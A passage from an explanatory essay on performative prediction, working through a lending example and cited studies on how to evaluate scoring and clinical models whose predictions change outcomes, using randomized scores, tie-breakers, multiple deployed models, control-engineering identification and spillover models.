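Suppose the lender offers a cheap loan and an expensive one, and applicants with x = 10 default at a rate of 10 on the cheap loan and 30 on the expensive one. With a score of 20, half of them get the expensive loan, depending only on which loan officer happens to handle the file. The default rate is then 20, as before. Every applicant with x = 10 has the same score, but the log contains both kinds of loan, so both default rates can be calculated from it. If officers who saw a score of 10 would give the expensive loan to only a quarter of these applicants, the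 default rate under the candidate would correctly be calculated as 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 15.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) prove a general version of this result for software that gives predictions to a human decision-maker, in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*. Records that include the decision are enough if, among cases with the same features and the same decision, the outcome does not depend on which system is in use. As above, the calculation weights the average outcome after each decision in the old records by how often people would make that decision with the new system.

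Getting those new weights seems to require deploying the new system, but Boeken and colleagues suggest an alternative. One doctor sees the new prediction and writes down the treatment they would choose, while a second doctor, who has not seen it, decides what treatment the patient gets. A lender could likewise show its officers the new system's scores for a sample of applications and record which loan they would offer.

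The method still needs coverage, but now in the decisions, so applicants with the same features must sometimes have received different loans. That never happens at a lender that sets interest rates from a fixed table. If officers give the expensive loan to applicants they distrust, the log must also include their reasons. Finally, the prediction must affect the outcome only through the loan decision. This condition fails if, for example, a collections department uses the score to decide whom to call. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this last condition before the new system is in use.

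The numerical example from Boeken and colleagues lacks some of the data its estimate needs. In a simulated population, about half of the people have a bad outcome. A model then raises an alarm for everyone with a predicted risk above one half, and staff respond to each alarm with an action that removes the risk completely. The share with a bad outcome falls to about 1 in 33. When the developers retrain the model on the new records, it predicts low risk for the people who were at high risk before the action. It stops raising alarms, and the share climbs back to about half. Boeken and colleagues use the recorded actions to estimate this increase, 0.47, before the retrained model goes into use. But those records contain no high-risk person who went without the action, so the estimate depends on fitting a curve to people at low risk and extending it to the rest. This works here because the curve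 has the right shape.

### Accuracy and calibration

Good performance on held-out data does not show that the records have coverage or that a model is safe to use. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin) discusses a model of deaths from pneumonia, based on a study from Pittsburgh, that predicted a lower risk for patients with a history of asthma. The hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. The model was accurate for patients treated this way, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent people with asthma home.

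People would at least notice that mistake when those patients died. Zezulka and Genin consider the opposite case worse. If an employment office denies training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, many of them will stay unemployed, and the model's accuracy will remain high "for the wrong reason".

Calibration means that predictions match observed rates, so that 20% of the applicants with a predicted default risk of 20% do default. The lender's model is perfectly calibrated, but a model whose scores have no effect on defaults can be too, so calibration can't show whether the lender's predictions affect defaults.

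Medical studies often report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC can rise while a model harms patients. Their radiotherapy example can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and when everyone gets radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive for six months. A model that predicts these rates has an AUC of 0.60. The hospital then withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, and their survival falls to 20%. Ten more patients in every hundred die within six months, yet the AUC rises to 0.71. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models also rose by more than 0.1.

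Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on who received the treatment before the model arrived, and on whether the hospital now treats the patients with the worst or the best outlook:

| Who is treated with the model | Who was treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
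| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

These results assume a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. Most hospitals were already treating some patients and not others, a case that van Amsterdam and colleagues leave to future work.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated on the old records and stays calibrated after deployment, then it either changed no treatments or changed them only where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, calibration fails because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the hospital refits the model to the new records, the refitted model will correctly predict 20% from then on. An analyst who has only the later records, as the lender does,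 cannot see that anything changed.

### Monitoring a model that changes outcomes

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from US and European medical regulators on monitoring AI has focused on predictive performance. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, examine how measures of performance can mislead when a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians arrange early follow-up appointments for the patients it flags. If the appointments work, fewer flagged patients return, so the model's predictions of return look less accurate than they are. Patients without an appointment tend to have a lower risk, which makes its predictions that patients will not return look more accurate than they are.

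Analysts can correct for this by weighting patients by their chance of receiving an appointment, but only if some patients of every kind receive one and some do not. Feng and colleagues note that this condition fails more often when the model is more accurate. This is probably because clinicians follow a model they trust.

One of their methods needs no coverage. It compares each patient's outcome with the risk the model predicted for the care the patient received. In simulations where patients' risk suddenly rose after the first 500, this was consistently the most powerful of the methods that adjusted for treatment. But it can only detect errors in predictions about care patients receive. If high-risk patients always get an appointment, the method provides no information about what would happen to them without one.

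Researchers have to interfere with a model's predictions to detect their effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl assign predictions at random. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) temporarily replaces the model with a checkerboard pattern, which divides cases into groups by the value of a feature and gives neighbouring groups opposite predictions. The groups swap predictions after a fixed period, and a statistical test checks whether the incoming data shift in response. Hospitals can also keep a hold-out set, a group of patients who get standard care whatever the model predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this is hard to arrange for models that predict readmission or death.

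## Randomizing the predictions

The most direct way to get coverage is to make part of each prediction random. Suppose the lender tosses a coin for every applicant and issues a score two points above or two points below the deployed model's. Applicants with x = 10 then receive 18 or 22 instead of 20, and the four rules that fitted the old loans equally well no longer agree:

| Rule | Forecast at x = 10 if ŷ = 18 | Forecast at x = 10 if ŷ = 22 |
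|---|---|---|
| x + 0.5ŷ | 19 | 21 |
| 2x | 20 | 20 |
| ŷ | 18 | 22 |
| 3x − 0.5ŷ | 21 | 19 |

With enough loans, the lender will observe default rates of 19 and 21 percent, which match only the true rule's forecasts. The default rate rises by two points when the score rises by four, so each extra point of score raises the default rate by half a point.

A coin toss is unrelated to anything about the applicant, unlike a loan officer's override. The applicants who received a score of 22 are therefore similar, on average, to those who received 18 in every other way, including traits nobody recorded, so only the score can explain why the applicants who received 22 default more often.

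The algebra from the old records changes in the same way. The issued score is now 2x + ν, where ν is the random part. Putting this into ax + bŷ gives

(a + 2b)x + bν

From the old records, the lender could learn only that a + 2b = 2. In the new records, the slope of the default rate on ν gives b, and the lender can then calculate a as 2 − 2b.

### Which candidates the lender can evaluate

Proposition 4 in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper requires output overlap, meaning that for any given features, the randomized model could have issued every prediction that the candidate could issue. If this holds, M is identifiable at every pair of features and prediction that the candidate would produce, and the lender can forecast the results of deploying the candidate. The proposition does not restrict the shape of M. But when scores can take any value in a range, hardly any two are exactly equal,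 so in practice the analyst also has to assume that nearly equal scores have nearly equal effects.

The coin toss fails this condition for the candidate ŷ = x. That candidate would give applicants with x = 10 a score of 10, but the log contains only scores of 18 and 22 for them. The lender could randomize more, and at the extreme it could ignore the model and draw every score uniformly from 0 to 100. That would cover every candidate, but some applicants with a baseline risk of 5 would pay the interest charged at a score of 95.

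A milder option is to add noise that has no upper limit, such as Laplace noise, which is usually small but occasionally large. Organisations sometimes add it to published numbers so that they reveal little about any one person. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that such noise satisfies Proposition 4 for every candidate. But the proposition assumes unlimited data. If the noise has a standard deviation of two points, only about one in 2,400 applicants with x = 10 would receive a score of 10 or less. With normally distributed noise of the same size, the figure would be one in 3.5 million.

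Noise with a fixed limit covers only candidate models close to the deployed one. If the lender draws the noise evenly between −2 and +2, the log covers ŷ = x only for applicants with baseline risks up to 2. For the rest, the lender must extrapolate. At a baseline risk of 10, it must assume that the effect it measured for predictions between 18 and 22 also applies at a prediction of 10. This would be wrong if, for example, its table of interest rates had a large step at 15.

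In the Census simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the outcome model had done worse than a forecaster that ignored the prediction. After they added normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 to the deployed model, the outcome model forecast outcomes under the new model about as well as a forecaster trained on the new model's data. They then varied the amount of noise, with the effect of the prediction fixed at 0.5, and found that even very small amounts were enough.

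That result depends on favourable conditions. The true effect and the outcome model were both linear, so the effect of small differences in the prediction determined the effect of large ones. The researchers also had plenty of data. When they trained on only 5,000 records, the error grew and became more variable as the new model's predictions moved away from the deployed model's.

### Injecting noise into a live system

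*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) describes how to detect feedback by adding noise to the predictions of a model in daily use. In its example, a search engine promotes results that a classifier labels as news. The promoted results get more clicks, and the classifier treats clicks as a sign of news, so its next prediction is higher. Engineers could look for such loops by switching the classifier off, but other software may depend on it. Adding noise leaves the system running and can reveal feedback through channels that nobody thought of.

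The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the model's prediction for each case and draw a noise term ν from a known distribution with variance σ². Issue the sum of the two, and store both.
2. In the next period, fit a curve that forecasts each case's new prediction from its old one, before noise.
3. Subtract the curve's forecast from the new prediction, and regress the remainder on the noise.

If the feedback is linear, the estimated effect of a one-point change in the issued prediction is

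effect = Cov(remainder, ν) / Var(ν)

With n cases, the variance of this estimate is approximately

natural variance / (n × σ²)

The natural variance is the variance of the remainder, the part of the new prediction that the old one does not explain. If an analyst skipped the second step and regressed the new predictions directly on the noise, the estimate would still be right on average, but the natural variance would include all the differences between cases. Wager and colleagues prove that conditioning on the old prediction removes exactly the share of the variance that the curve explains.

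Nonlinear feedback can be estimated by fitting a flexible curve instead of a single slope. The noise reveals only differences between points on this curve, so its overall height remains unknown, but comparing the effects of two predictions requires only the differences.

Their pilot study used a classifier from a search engine and about 100,000 records from its logs. The researchers fitted the classifier on half of the records and simulated feedback in the other half over five periods. The simulation used about half a dozen rules, which raised certain features at random after a high prediction. These rules broke the method's assumption that feedback depends only on the issued prediction, yet the estimated curve had roughly the right shape. The pilot therefore shows that the method can recover feedback of a known size from realistic data, but it was not designed to test whether the live classifier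 caused any feedback.

Wager and colleagues measured effects on the model's later predictions, which arise because the features change. The lender wants to know the effect on defaults when the features stay fixed. The procedure still works if the outcome replaces the later prediction, because the argument requires only that the noise is independent of everything else that affects the result. In the second step, the lender would forecast default from x.

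Estimating the effect on defaults is harder for two reasons. First, a default can take months to occur, whereas a new prediction may be available the next day. Second, Wager and colleagues assume that a given prediction has the same effect on every case, but M allows the effect to differ between low-risk and high-risk borrowers. A lender that suspects such a difference has to estimate the effect separately for each group, with fewer loans in each.

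The people and programs that act on the score must see only the noisy version. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how a team could "secretly" add noise to a classifier that other teams use to select ads, and never give them the original value. If loan officers could see both numbers, some would act on the original, and the noise would have less effect on the loans than the calculation assumes.

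### How many loans the lender needs

The lender can use the variance formula to work out how many loans the experiment needs. Suppose first that the outcome is graded, such as the percentage of a loan that the borrower fails to repay, and that its standard deviation is 10 points among borrowers with the same x. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the estimated effect with n loans is 10 / (2 × √n). Reducing the standard error to 0.05 then takes 10,000 loans, or 40,000 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

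These numbers assume that the lender conditions on x. With baseline risks spread evenly between 0 and 50, average outcomes under the deployed model range from 0 to 100. If the lender did not condition on x, this variation would add about 833 to the natural variance of 100, and the lender would need about 93,000 loans instead of 10,000.

The outcome varies much more if the lender records only whether each borrower defaulted. Its value is then 0 or 100, and across the loan book it differs from the expected default rate with a standard deviation of about 41 points. The lender then needs about 170,000 loans with noise of 2, or 670,000 with noise of 1. Conditioning on x also helps less, because most of the variation comes from chance rather than differences in baseline risk. Without conditioning, the lender would need about 250,000 loans with noise of 2.

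When the lender extends the result to a distant candidate, the standard error of 0.05 on the effect of 0.5 is multiplied by the difference between the two models' scores. For applicants with x = 10, the candidate's score is ten points lower than the deployed model's, so the forecast of their default rate has a standard error of about half a point. At x = 50, the scores differ by 50 points and the standard error is 2.5 points. Both figures assume that the effect is linear.

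The distribution of the noise matters as well as its size. Wager and colleagues suggest that if the harm from the noise depends only on the largest change anyone receives, adding or subtracting that amount with equal probability is a good choice. This gives three times the variance of noise drawn evenly from the same range, so the lender needs a third as many loans to measure a linear effect. But it produces only two scores for each value of x, so the lender cannot tell whether the effect is curved between them.

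More noise also makes the issued predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, with 100,000 cases per week, and used each week's estimate of the feedback to remove it from the next week's predictions. Added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave unstable corrections, while 1.3 made the early predictions worse without improving later ones much. About 0.7 worked best. The natural noise in that simulation had a standard deviation of 1, and the right amount of added noise depends on the system.

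### Testing for any effect at all

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for organisations that only want to know whether their predictions affect outcomes. An organisation can run it before training a model. The organisation assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, then later counts how many cases in each group had the outcome. A chi-squared test checks whether the two rates differ by more than chance would explain. The test does not need the cases' features because the coin toss makes the groups comparable.

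They also derive how many cases the test requires. If p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates after predictions of 0 and 1, and s is their sum, the number in each group is

N = 3.841 × (2s − s²) / (2(p₀ − p₁)²)

The constant 3.841 is the value the chi-squared statistic must exceed for significance at the 5% level. The difference between the rates appears squared in the denominator, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many cases. For rates of 10% and 12%, the formula gives about 1,880 cases per group.

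An organisation that used this number would miss a real effect about half the time. Gower-Winter and Krempl get it by calculating the average table of outcomes and setting its chi-squared statistic equal to the critical value. In an experiment, the observed difference is smaller than average about as often as it is larger, and when it is smaller, the test does not detect the effect. Medical trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detection, which would require about 3,800 cases per group for rates of 10% and 12%.

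In the Mexican credit card experiment, a 30-percentage-point cut in interest rates lowered default from 19% to 16.5%. For a difference of that size, the formula gives about 1,800 borrowers per group, but an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 3,700 per group. A lender whose scores move interest rates by only a few points would need far more borrowers.

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for combinations of rates that a given budget is too small to tell apart. They confirmed in simulations that these regions shrink as the number of cases grows. They also compared their test with an existing method that tracks changes in a deployed model's true positive rate, the share of actual positive cases it identifies. Their test detected effects more consistently with a tenth of the data, though they had to rebuild the other method from a written description.

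To test on real data, they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The position stood in for the prediction, and a click was the outcome. Comparing left with right, they found an effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100,000 records from each section. The test detected an effect in 52% of the men's samples and 2% of the women's.

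This example mainly shows how much data it takes to detect a tiny effect, because a shirt's position on a page is not a prediction about the customer. The 52% adds no evidence that the effect exists, since the samples came from the same records that had already given a significant result. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the women's section to measure false alarms, but a p-value of 0.87 does not prove that position has no effect there.

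Discarding most of the records without a click, so that clicks made up half of the data, improved detection. With 1,000 records from the men's section, the detection rate rose from 5% to 23%. This could save a lender some analysis work, but it would not reduce the number of borrowers who receive random scores, because the lender can't choose which records to keep until it sees who defaults.

A more basic limitation is that the test compares overall rates. If a high score makes default more likely for some borrowers and less likely for others, the two effects can cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that when effects differ between cases, a significant result still shows that predictions affect outcomes, but a non-significant result does not rule this out.

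### Using one set of random data for many aims

An example from Kim and Perdomo shows how complete this cancellation can be. There are two kinds of people, x = 1 and x = −1, in equal numbers, and two possible predictions, ŷ = 1 and ŷ = −1. The probability of the outcome is

0.5 + βxŷ

with β between 0 and 0.5. The outcome is therefore likelier when the prediction matches the type of person. If β is 0.4, a matching prediction gives a probability of 90% and a mismatch gives 10%. But if the predictions are random, half of the people in each group have the outcome whatever β is, so the chi-squared test finds nothing.

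Kim and Perdomo use the example to show that a standard outcome model can fail even on perfectly randomized data. Randomization makes the right answer identifiable, but it doesn't guarantee that a given fitting method will find it. Logistic regression on x and ŷ, for instance, would return a probability of 50% for everyone, because neither variable by itself is related to the outcome. Adding the product xŷ to the inputs solves the problem here, but in general nobody knows in advance which terms to include.

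Their own solution is to learn an outcome model that is good enough for choosing predictions under many objectives, without trying to learn M exactly. The objective might be to forecast defaults accurately, to prevent as many as possible, or some mixture of the two. They call such a model a performative omnipredictor. For each objective on a list, the user picks the prediction that is best according to the model. The average result must then be at most slightly worse than that of the best rule in a chosen comparison set, such as all simple scoring formulas.

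The algorithm starts with an outcome model that gives a probability of 50% for every case and every prediction. It then looks for an objective and a rule for which the model's estimate of the average result is off by more than a tolerance ε. Whenever it finds such a pair, it adjusts the model to reduce the error and searches again. The rules it checks include those in the comparison set and those the current model recommends.

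Randomizing the predictions lets an analyst evaluate a rule without deploying it. The analyst looks at the cases whose random prediction happened to equal the one the rule would have issued. If there are ten possible scores, about one loan in ten will match. Because chance selected these loans, their average outcome estimates what the rule would achieve for all loans. The analyst can therefore use the same experiment to evaluate a very large number of rules.

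The algorithm has checked that the final model's forecasts are within ε of the actual performance of its recommended rule and of every rule in the comparison set. The model recommends the rule it forecasts to perform best, so the recommended rule can be worse than the best rule in the set by at most 2ε.

Kim and Perdomo prove that the number of corrections is at most k/ε², where k is the number of possible predictions, ε is the tolerance, and the objectives range from 0 to 1. With ten scores and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 4,000 corrections. The number of cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules and objectives, but it grows faster with the number of possible predictions and the precision demanded.

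This holds however complicated M is, which is a considerable advantage over fitting a formula. But the theorem requires each person's prediction to be drawn evenly from all the possible values, so it does not cover a lender that can add only two points of noise.

### Who pays for random scores

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write that an organisation may refuse to randomize its predictions because doing so can harm users or third parties and makes the service less valuable to customers who expect the best available prediction. They add that in lending, random scores would mean random interest rates, which are currently impossible to observe because of regulation.

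Some lenders, including the Mexican bank, have nonetheless randomized their interest rates. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) describes an experiment in which a large South African lender mailed 58,000 offers with random interest rates to former clients. The lender served the working poor, and its median loan was about $150, according to *Identifying Information Asymmetries in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL. Regulation is therefore not an obstacle everywhere, although both experiments randomized the interest rate and not a risk score.

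The South African design also addresses a problem that a lender would face with random scores. A high rate can lead applicants to decline the loan, and those who still accept may be riskier than average. Comparing only the people who borrowed would bring back the hidden differences that randomization was meant to remove. Karlan and Zinman therefore randomized the rate twice. Each letter offered one rate, and borrowers who accepted it then learned the second, which they would pay. Among people who had accepted the same offer, differences in repayment could only come from the second rate.

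An obvious way to limit the harm is to keep the noise small. This protects each borrower, but it does not reduce the total number of people who default because of the experiment. The table below compares three designs that measure the effect in the lending example with the same standard error of 0.05, using records of who defaulted:

| Random part of the score | Loans needed | Largest change in one borrower's default risk | Extra defaults among borrowers with raised scores |
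|---|---|---|---|
| Plus or minus 1 point | 670,000 | 0.5 points | 1,700 |
| Plus or minus 2 points | 170,000 | 1 point | 850 |
| Any score from 0 to 100 | 1,000 | 50 points | 80 |

In each design, lowered scores prevent about as many defaults as raised scores cause, so the lender's total hardly changes. But halving the noise quadruples the number of loans needed and halves the harm per loan, so twice as many people default because their scores were randomly raised. Whether spreading the risk over many borrowers through small changes is fairer than exposing a thousand people to large ones is an ethical question, and most lenders and regulators would probably find the small changes easier to defend.

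The lender could also use noise that only lowers scores. The noise doesn't have to average zero for the estimate, but it does have to be independent of everything else. No borrower would then pay more than under the deployed model, and the lender would lose some interest.

Keeping the noise secret is harder to justify outside an advertising system. A doctor who does not know that a risk score contains noise may rely on it too much. If doctors are told, they may give the score less weight, and the experiment then measures the effect of a score they trust less than the one they will see later.

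In medicine, even one random prediction can do unacceptable harm. Gower-Winter and Krempl discuss a model that helps to decide who receives palliative care and who receives treatment meant to cure. If a fair coin set the predictions, half of the patients whom treatment could save would get the wrong one, and an experiment to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 12% would need about 7,700 patients. They also argue for testing, because finding an effect before deployment may prevent harm from a model whose effects nobody has checked. But they conclude that if the effect is subtle and the experiments needed to find it are unethical, it may be wrong to deploy a model at all unless another method can settle the question.

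Hospitals and lenders can avoid the worst cases by randomizing only near-ties. In a tie-breaker design, people at the top of a ranking get a treatment, people at the bottom do not, and chance decides for a group in the middle. A study of student aid in Nebraska used this design. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to a 1969 paper by Campbell, in which chance decided between people with identical scores.

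Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated how much information is lost by randomizing fewer people. They compared each design with a strict cutoff, which randomizes nobody and relies on straight lines fitted on either side. If people are spread evenly along the ranking and the lines are correct, randomizing everyone is four times as efficient as the cutoff, so it needs a quarter of the people for the same precision. Randomizing the middle half is 2.3 times as efficient, and randomizing the middle fifth only 1.2 times. Because a treatment usually helps people at the top of the ranking most, they suggest choosing the smallest random group that gives acceptable precision.

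A lender that gives cheap loans to applicants with scores below 40 and expensive ones to the rest could choose the loan at random only for scores between 35 and 45, where it has least reason to prefer either loan. The same argument applies to patients for whom doctors have no clear preference between two treatments. But this experiment provides coverage only for people in the middle, and the lender's candidate model would make large changes to the scores of high-risk applicants too. If the lender is willing to use the candidate's scores for some applicants, it can assign each applicant at random to the old model or the candidate, which provides coverage exactly where it is needed to evaluate the candidate.

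## Comparing several deployed models

Most lenders replace their scoring model from time to time, and a second model can supply the coverage that a single deterministic model lacks, even if the second is also deterministic. Suppose a lender scores some applicants with ŷ = 2x and others with ŷ = x, and keeps records from both models. Applicants with x = 10 default at a rate of 20% when the first model gives them a score of 20, and 15% when the second gives them a score of 10. A ten-point difference in score therefore changes the default rate by five percentage points, so each predicted point adds 0.5 percentage points to the default rate.

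### What a second model adds

The first model's records gave one equation, a + 2b = 2. The default rate under the second model is 1.5x, which gives another, a + b = 1.5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b = 0.5, so a = 1. Of the four rules that fitted the old loans, only x + 0.5ŷ also fits the new ones.

For any two deterministic models f₁ and f₂, the calculation is

effect at x = (M(x, f₁(x)) − M(x, f₂(x))) / (f₁(x) − f₂(x))

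The lender can do this separately for each value of x, so it doesn't need to know how baseline risk affects default, and the effect of a predicted point may differ between low-risk and high-risk borrowers. But the calculation gives only the average effect between the two scores. Suppose the lender charges one interest rate for scores up to 15 and a higher one above that, and applicants with x = 10 default at a rate of 15 under the lower interest rate and 20 under the higher one. The two models would produce the same records as before, but a straight line between the two results would forecast a default rate of 16 at a score of 12, when the true rate is 15.

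A third model, ŷ = 1.5x, would give these applicants a score of 15. They would default at a rate of 17.5 if the effect is linear and 15 if it is a step. Each further model adds one point to the curve at every x where its prediction differs from the earlier models' predictions. With k different predictions at a given x, the lender can fit a polynomial of degree k − 1, but must still assume what happens between and beyond those predictions.

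The formula divides zero by zero wherever two models give the same score. Both models give applicants with x = 0 a score of zero, so those applicants' records contain no information about the effect. Where the scores are close but not equal, the lender needs many more loans. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.05 from records of who defaulted, it needs about 1,000 loans per model at x = 40, where the scores differ by 40 points, 11,500 at x = 10, and 67,500 at x = 2. If the lender assumes that the effect is the same for everyone, it can pool these groups, and most of the information will come from high-risk applicants.

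Routine retraining may not produce a second model. The lender's deployed model is stable, so refitting it to the records collected while it was deployed gives 2x again.

### Four ways to deploy two models

The cleanest scheme assigns each applicant at random to one of the models. If a recession adds three percentage points to everyone's default rate, the rates at x = 10 become 23% under the old model and 18% under the new one, and the difference still gives an effect of 0.5. The drawback is that two applicants with identical records can receive different interest rates on the same day.

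The lender could instead assign each branch a single model for all its applicants. This is easier to run and explain but gives less precise estimates. Suppose local conditions make default rates vary between branches with a standard deviation of three percentage points, even among applicants with the same x. With ten branches on each model, the estimated effect at x = 10 has a standard error of at least 0.13, however many loans each branch makes. Lowering the standard error to 0.05 would require 72 branches on each model.

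In a staggered rollout, some branches switch in January and the rest in July. Comparing each branch with its own past removes permanent differences between branches. If the recession also begins in January, the default rate at x = 10 falls from 20 to 18 in the branches that have switched and rises from 20 to 23 in the others. The two changes differ by five points, so the estimate is again 0.5. Economists call comparing changes in this way difference-in-differences.

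The comparison relies on the recession hitting both sets of branches equally. If the recession adds three points where the model has changed and only one point elsewhere, the rates are 18 and 21, and the estimated effect is 0.3. Such imbalances are more likely if managers choose which branches go first, for example by starting with those that have the worst losses, and less likely if the order is random.

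The comparison may also end too early. It stops in July, when the last branches switch, but defaults take months to appear, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that applicants may take years to adapt to a new lending model.

Replacing the model for everyone at once is the simplest scheme, but it is the most vulnerable to other changes. The default rate at x = 10 was 20 before the switch and would have been 15 after it, but the recession makes it 18. The lender sees a drop of two points for a ten-point cut in scores and estimates an effect of 0.2. A recession that added five points would reduce the estimate to zero, and a boom that removed three would raise it to 0.8. Data on more loans would not correct any of these errors.

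Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that data change over time for many reasons, while the standard theory of performative prediction considers only changes caused by deploying a model. In that theory, a model produces the same data no matter when someone deploys it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner leave combining the theory with other causes of change to future work.

Applicants for whom the two models agree offer a partial check. Their scores have not changed, so any change in their default rate must have another cause. If the recession adds three points for everyone, the default rate at x = 0 rises from 0 to 3, and the lender can subtract those three points from the other groups. But a recession may well raise defaults more among risky borrowers. If it adds 0.3x, it adds three points at x = 10 but none at x = 0, so the check would not detect it, and the lender would estimate an effect of 0.2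 at every level of risk.

Switching back to the old model provides better evidence. If the recession persists after the switch, the default rate at x = 10 rises from 18 to 23, and this second comparison gives the correct 0.5. If the lender switches several times, on dates chosen at random, changes in the economy are unlikely to coincide with the switches.

### The same problem in control engineering

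Engineers faced this problem decades earlier, when they tried to learn how a machine or chemical process works while an automatic regulator was running it. The regulator sets the input according to the output, much as the lender's model sets the score according to the features. Engineers often cannot switch the regulator off, for safety or production reasons. In *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976) analysed when the records of such a system are enough to learn how the process works.

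One of their examples can be restated as a heated room. Each hour, a regulator measures how far the temperature is from its target and sets the heating in proportion:

next deviation = a × deviation + b × heating + noise

heating = g × deviation

Substituting the second line into the first gives

next deviation = (a + bg) × deviation + noise

The records determine only the sum a + bg. The lender's equation a + 2b = 2 has the same form, with 2 in place of g. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing g does not help, just as knowing its own scoring formula did not help the lender.

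Suppose g is −1 and the deviation halves every hour, so that a − b = 0.5. The room could be losing 10% of its deviation by itself and another 40% through the heater, or the heater could be broken and the room could be losing the full half by itself. If the engineer changes g to −0.5 and the room now keeps 70% of its deviation each hour, then a − 0.5b = 0.7. The two equations give a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, so the heater works.

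The difficulty arises when the feedback rule is linear, noiseless and fixed, and no outside signal enters the input. Switching between rules removes one of these conditions, and adding noise to the input removes another. An engineer who already knows a can also calculate b from a single rule.

Even under all these conditions, data collected under a fixed rule sometimes reveal the process. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived the exact requirements for processes with one input and one output. Suppose, for example, that the regulator in the heated room also responds to the deviation of an hour earlier, but the room itself does not respond to it directly. Any influence of that earlier deviation must then pass through the heating, so the data reveal b.

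But the engineer has to know beforehand that the room has no such memory. Gustavsson and colleagues show that adding any multiple of the regulator's equation to the equation of the process leaves the relation between recorded inputs and outputs unchanged. The engineer therefore cannot use the records afterward to confirm that they were sufficient to identify the process.

Their paper also reports that feedback does not necessarily make the estimates less accurate, and that the most informative experiment may even require it. A lender can therefore learn from two sensible scoring models while continuing to score applicants. But it is less safe for a lender than for an engineer to assume that the process stayed the same when the model changed, because an economy usually changes more than a boiler does.

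### When one borrower's score affects another

All these comparisons have assumed that there are no spillovers. Borrowers who pay more interest may have less money to lend to relatives or spend in local shops, which could make other people's defaults more likely. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention another route, in which people hear about each other's predictions and react with envy or encouragement. Their paper studies a simple model of spillovers, which goes back to the economist Charles Manski:

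Y = g(x) + αŷ + β × (average prediction of the person's neighbours) + noise

Suppose that in the lending example the direct effect α is 0.5, the neighbours' effect β is 0.2, and all neighbours have the same baseline risk. Under the old model, applicants with x = 10 and their neighbours all have scores of 20, so they default at a rate of 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 = 24. If the lender lowers one applicant's score to 10 and keeps the neighbours' scores at 20, that applicant's default risk falls to 19, a drop of 0.5 points per point of score reduction. If the lender replaces the model for everyone, the neighbours' scores also fall to 10 and the default rate falls to 17, a drop of 0.7 points per point of score reduction.

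Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. A lender that is deciding whether to replace its model needs the second, and experiments on scattered individuals measure the first. The choice of deployment scheme therefore matters again:

| Scheme | Estimate with a recession of 3 points and no spillovers | Estimate with spillovers and no recession |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of applicants | 0.5 | 0.5 |
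| Assignment of whole branches | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Staggered rollout by branch | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Replacement for everyone | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| *True effect of replacing the model* | *0.5* | *0.7* |

If the lender assigns applicants to models at random, people on both models have the same mix of neighbours, so the spillover raises both default rates equally and cancels out of the difference between them. Assigning whole branches to one model or the other includes the spillover in the estimate, provided that neighbours use the same branch. If a quarter of each person's neighbours belong to branches with the other model, the estimate falls to 0.6. A lender that varied the share of applicants on the new model from branch to branch could estimate the direct effect and the neighbours' effect separately.

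Proposition 7 in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' paper states when an ordinary outcome model, trained only on x and ŷ, captures the total effect without any data on who is whose neighbour. It requires that each person's prediction equals the average prediction of their neighbours. This would happen if neighbours had the same features and the model treated them alike. The average in the formula can then be replaced by ŷ, and the outcome becomes

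g(x) + (α + β)ŷ + noise

If the data also meet one of the usual conditions for identifiability, the outcome model learns α + β, which is 0.7 here. The proposition assumes that the direct effect is larger than the neighbours' effect and that both are positive.

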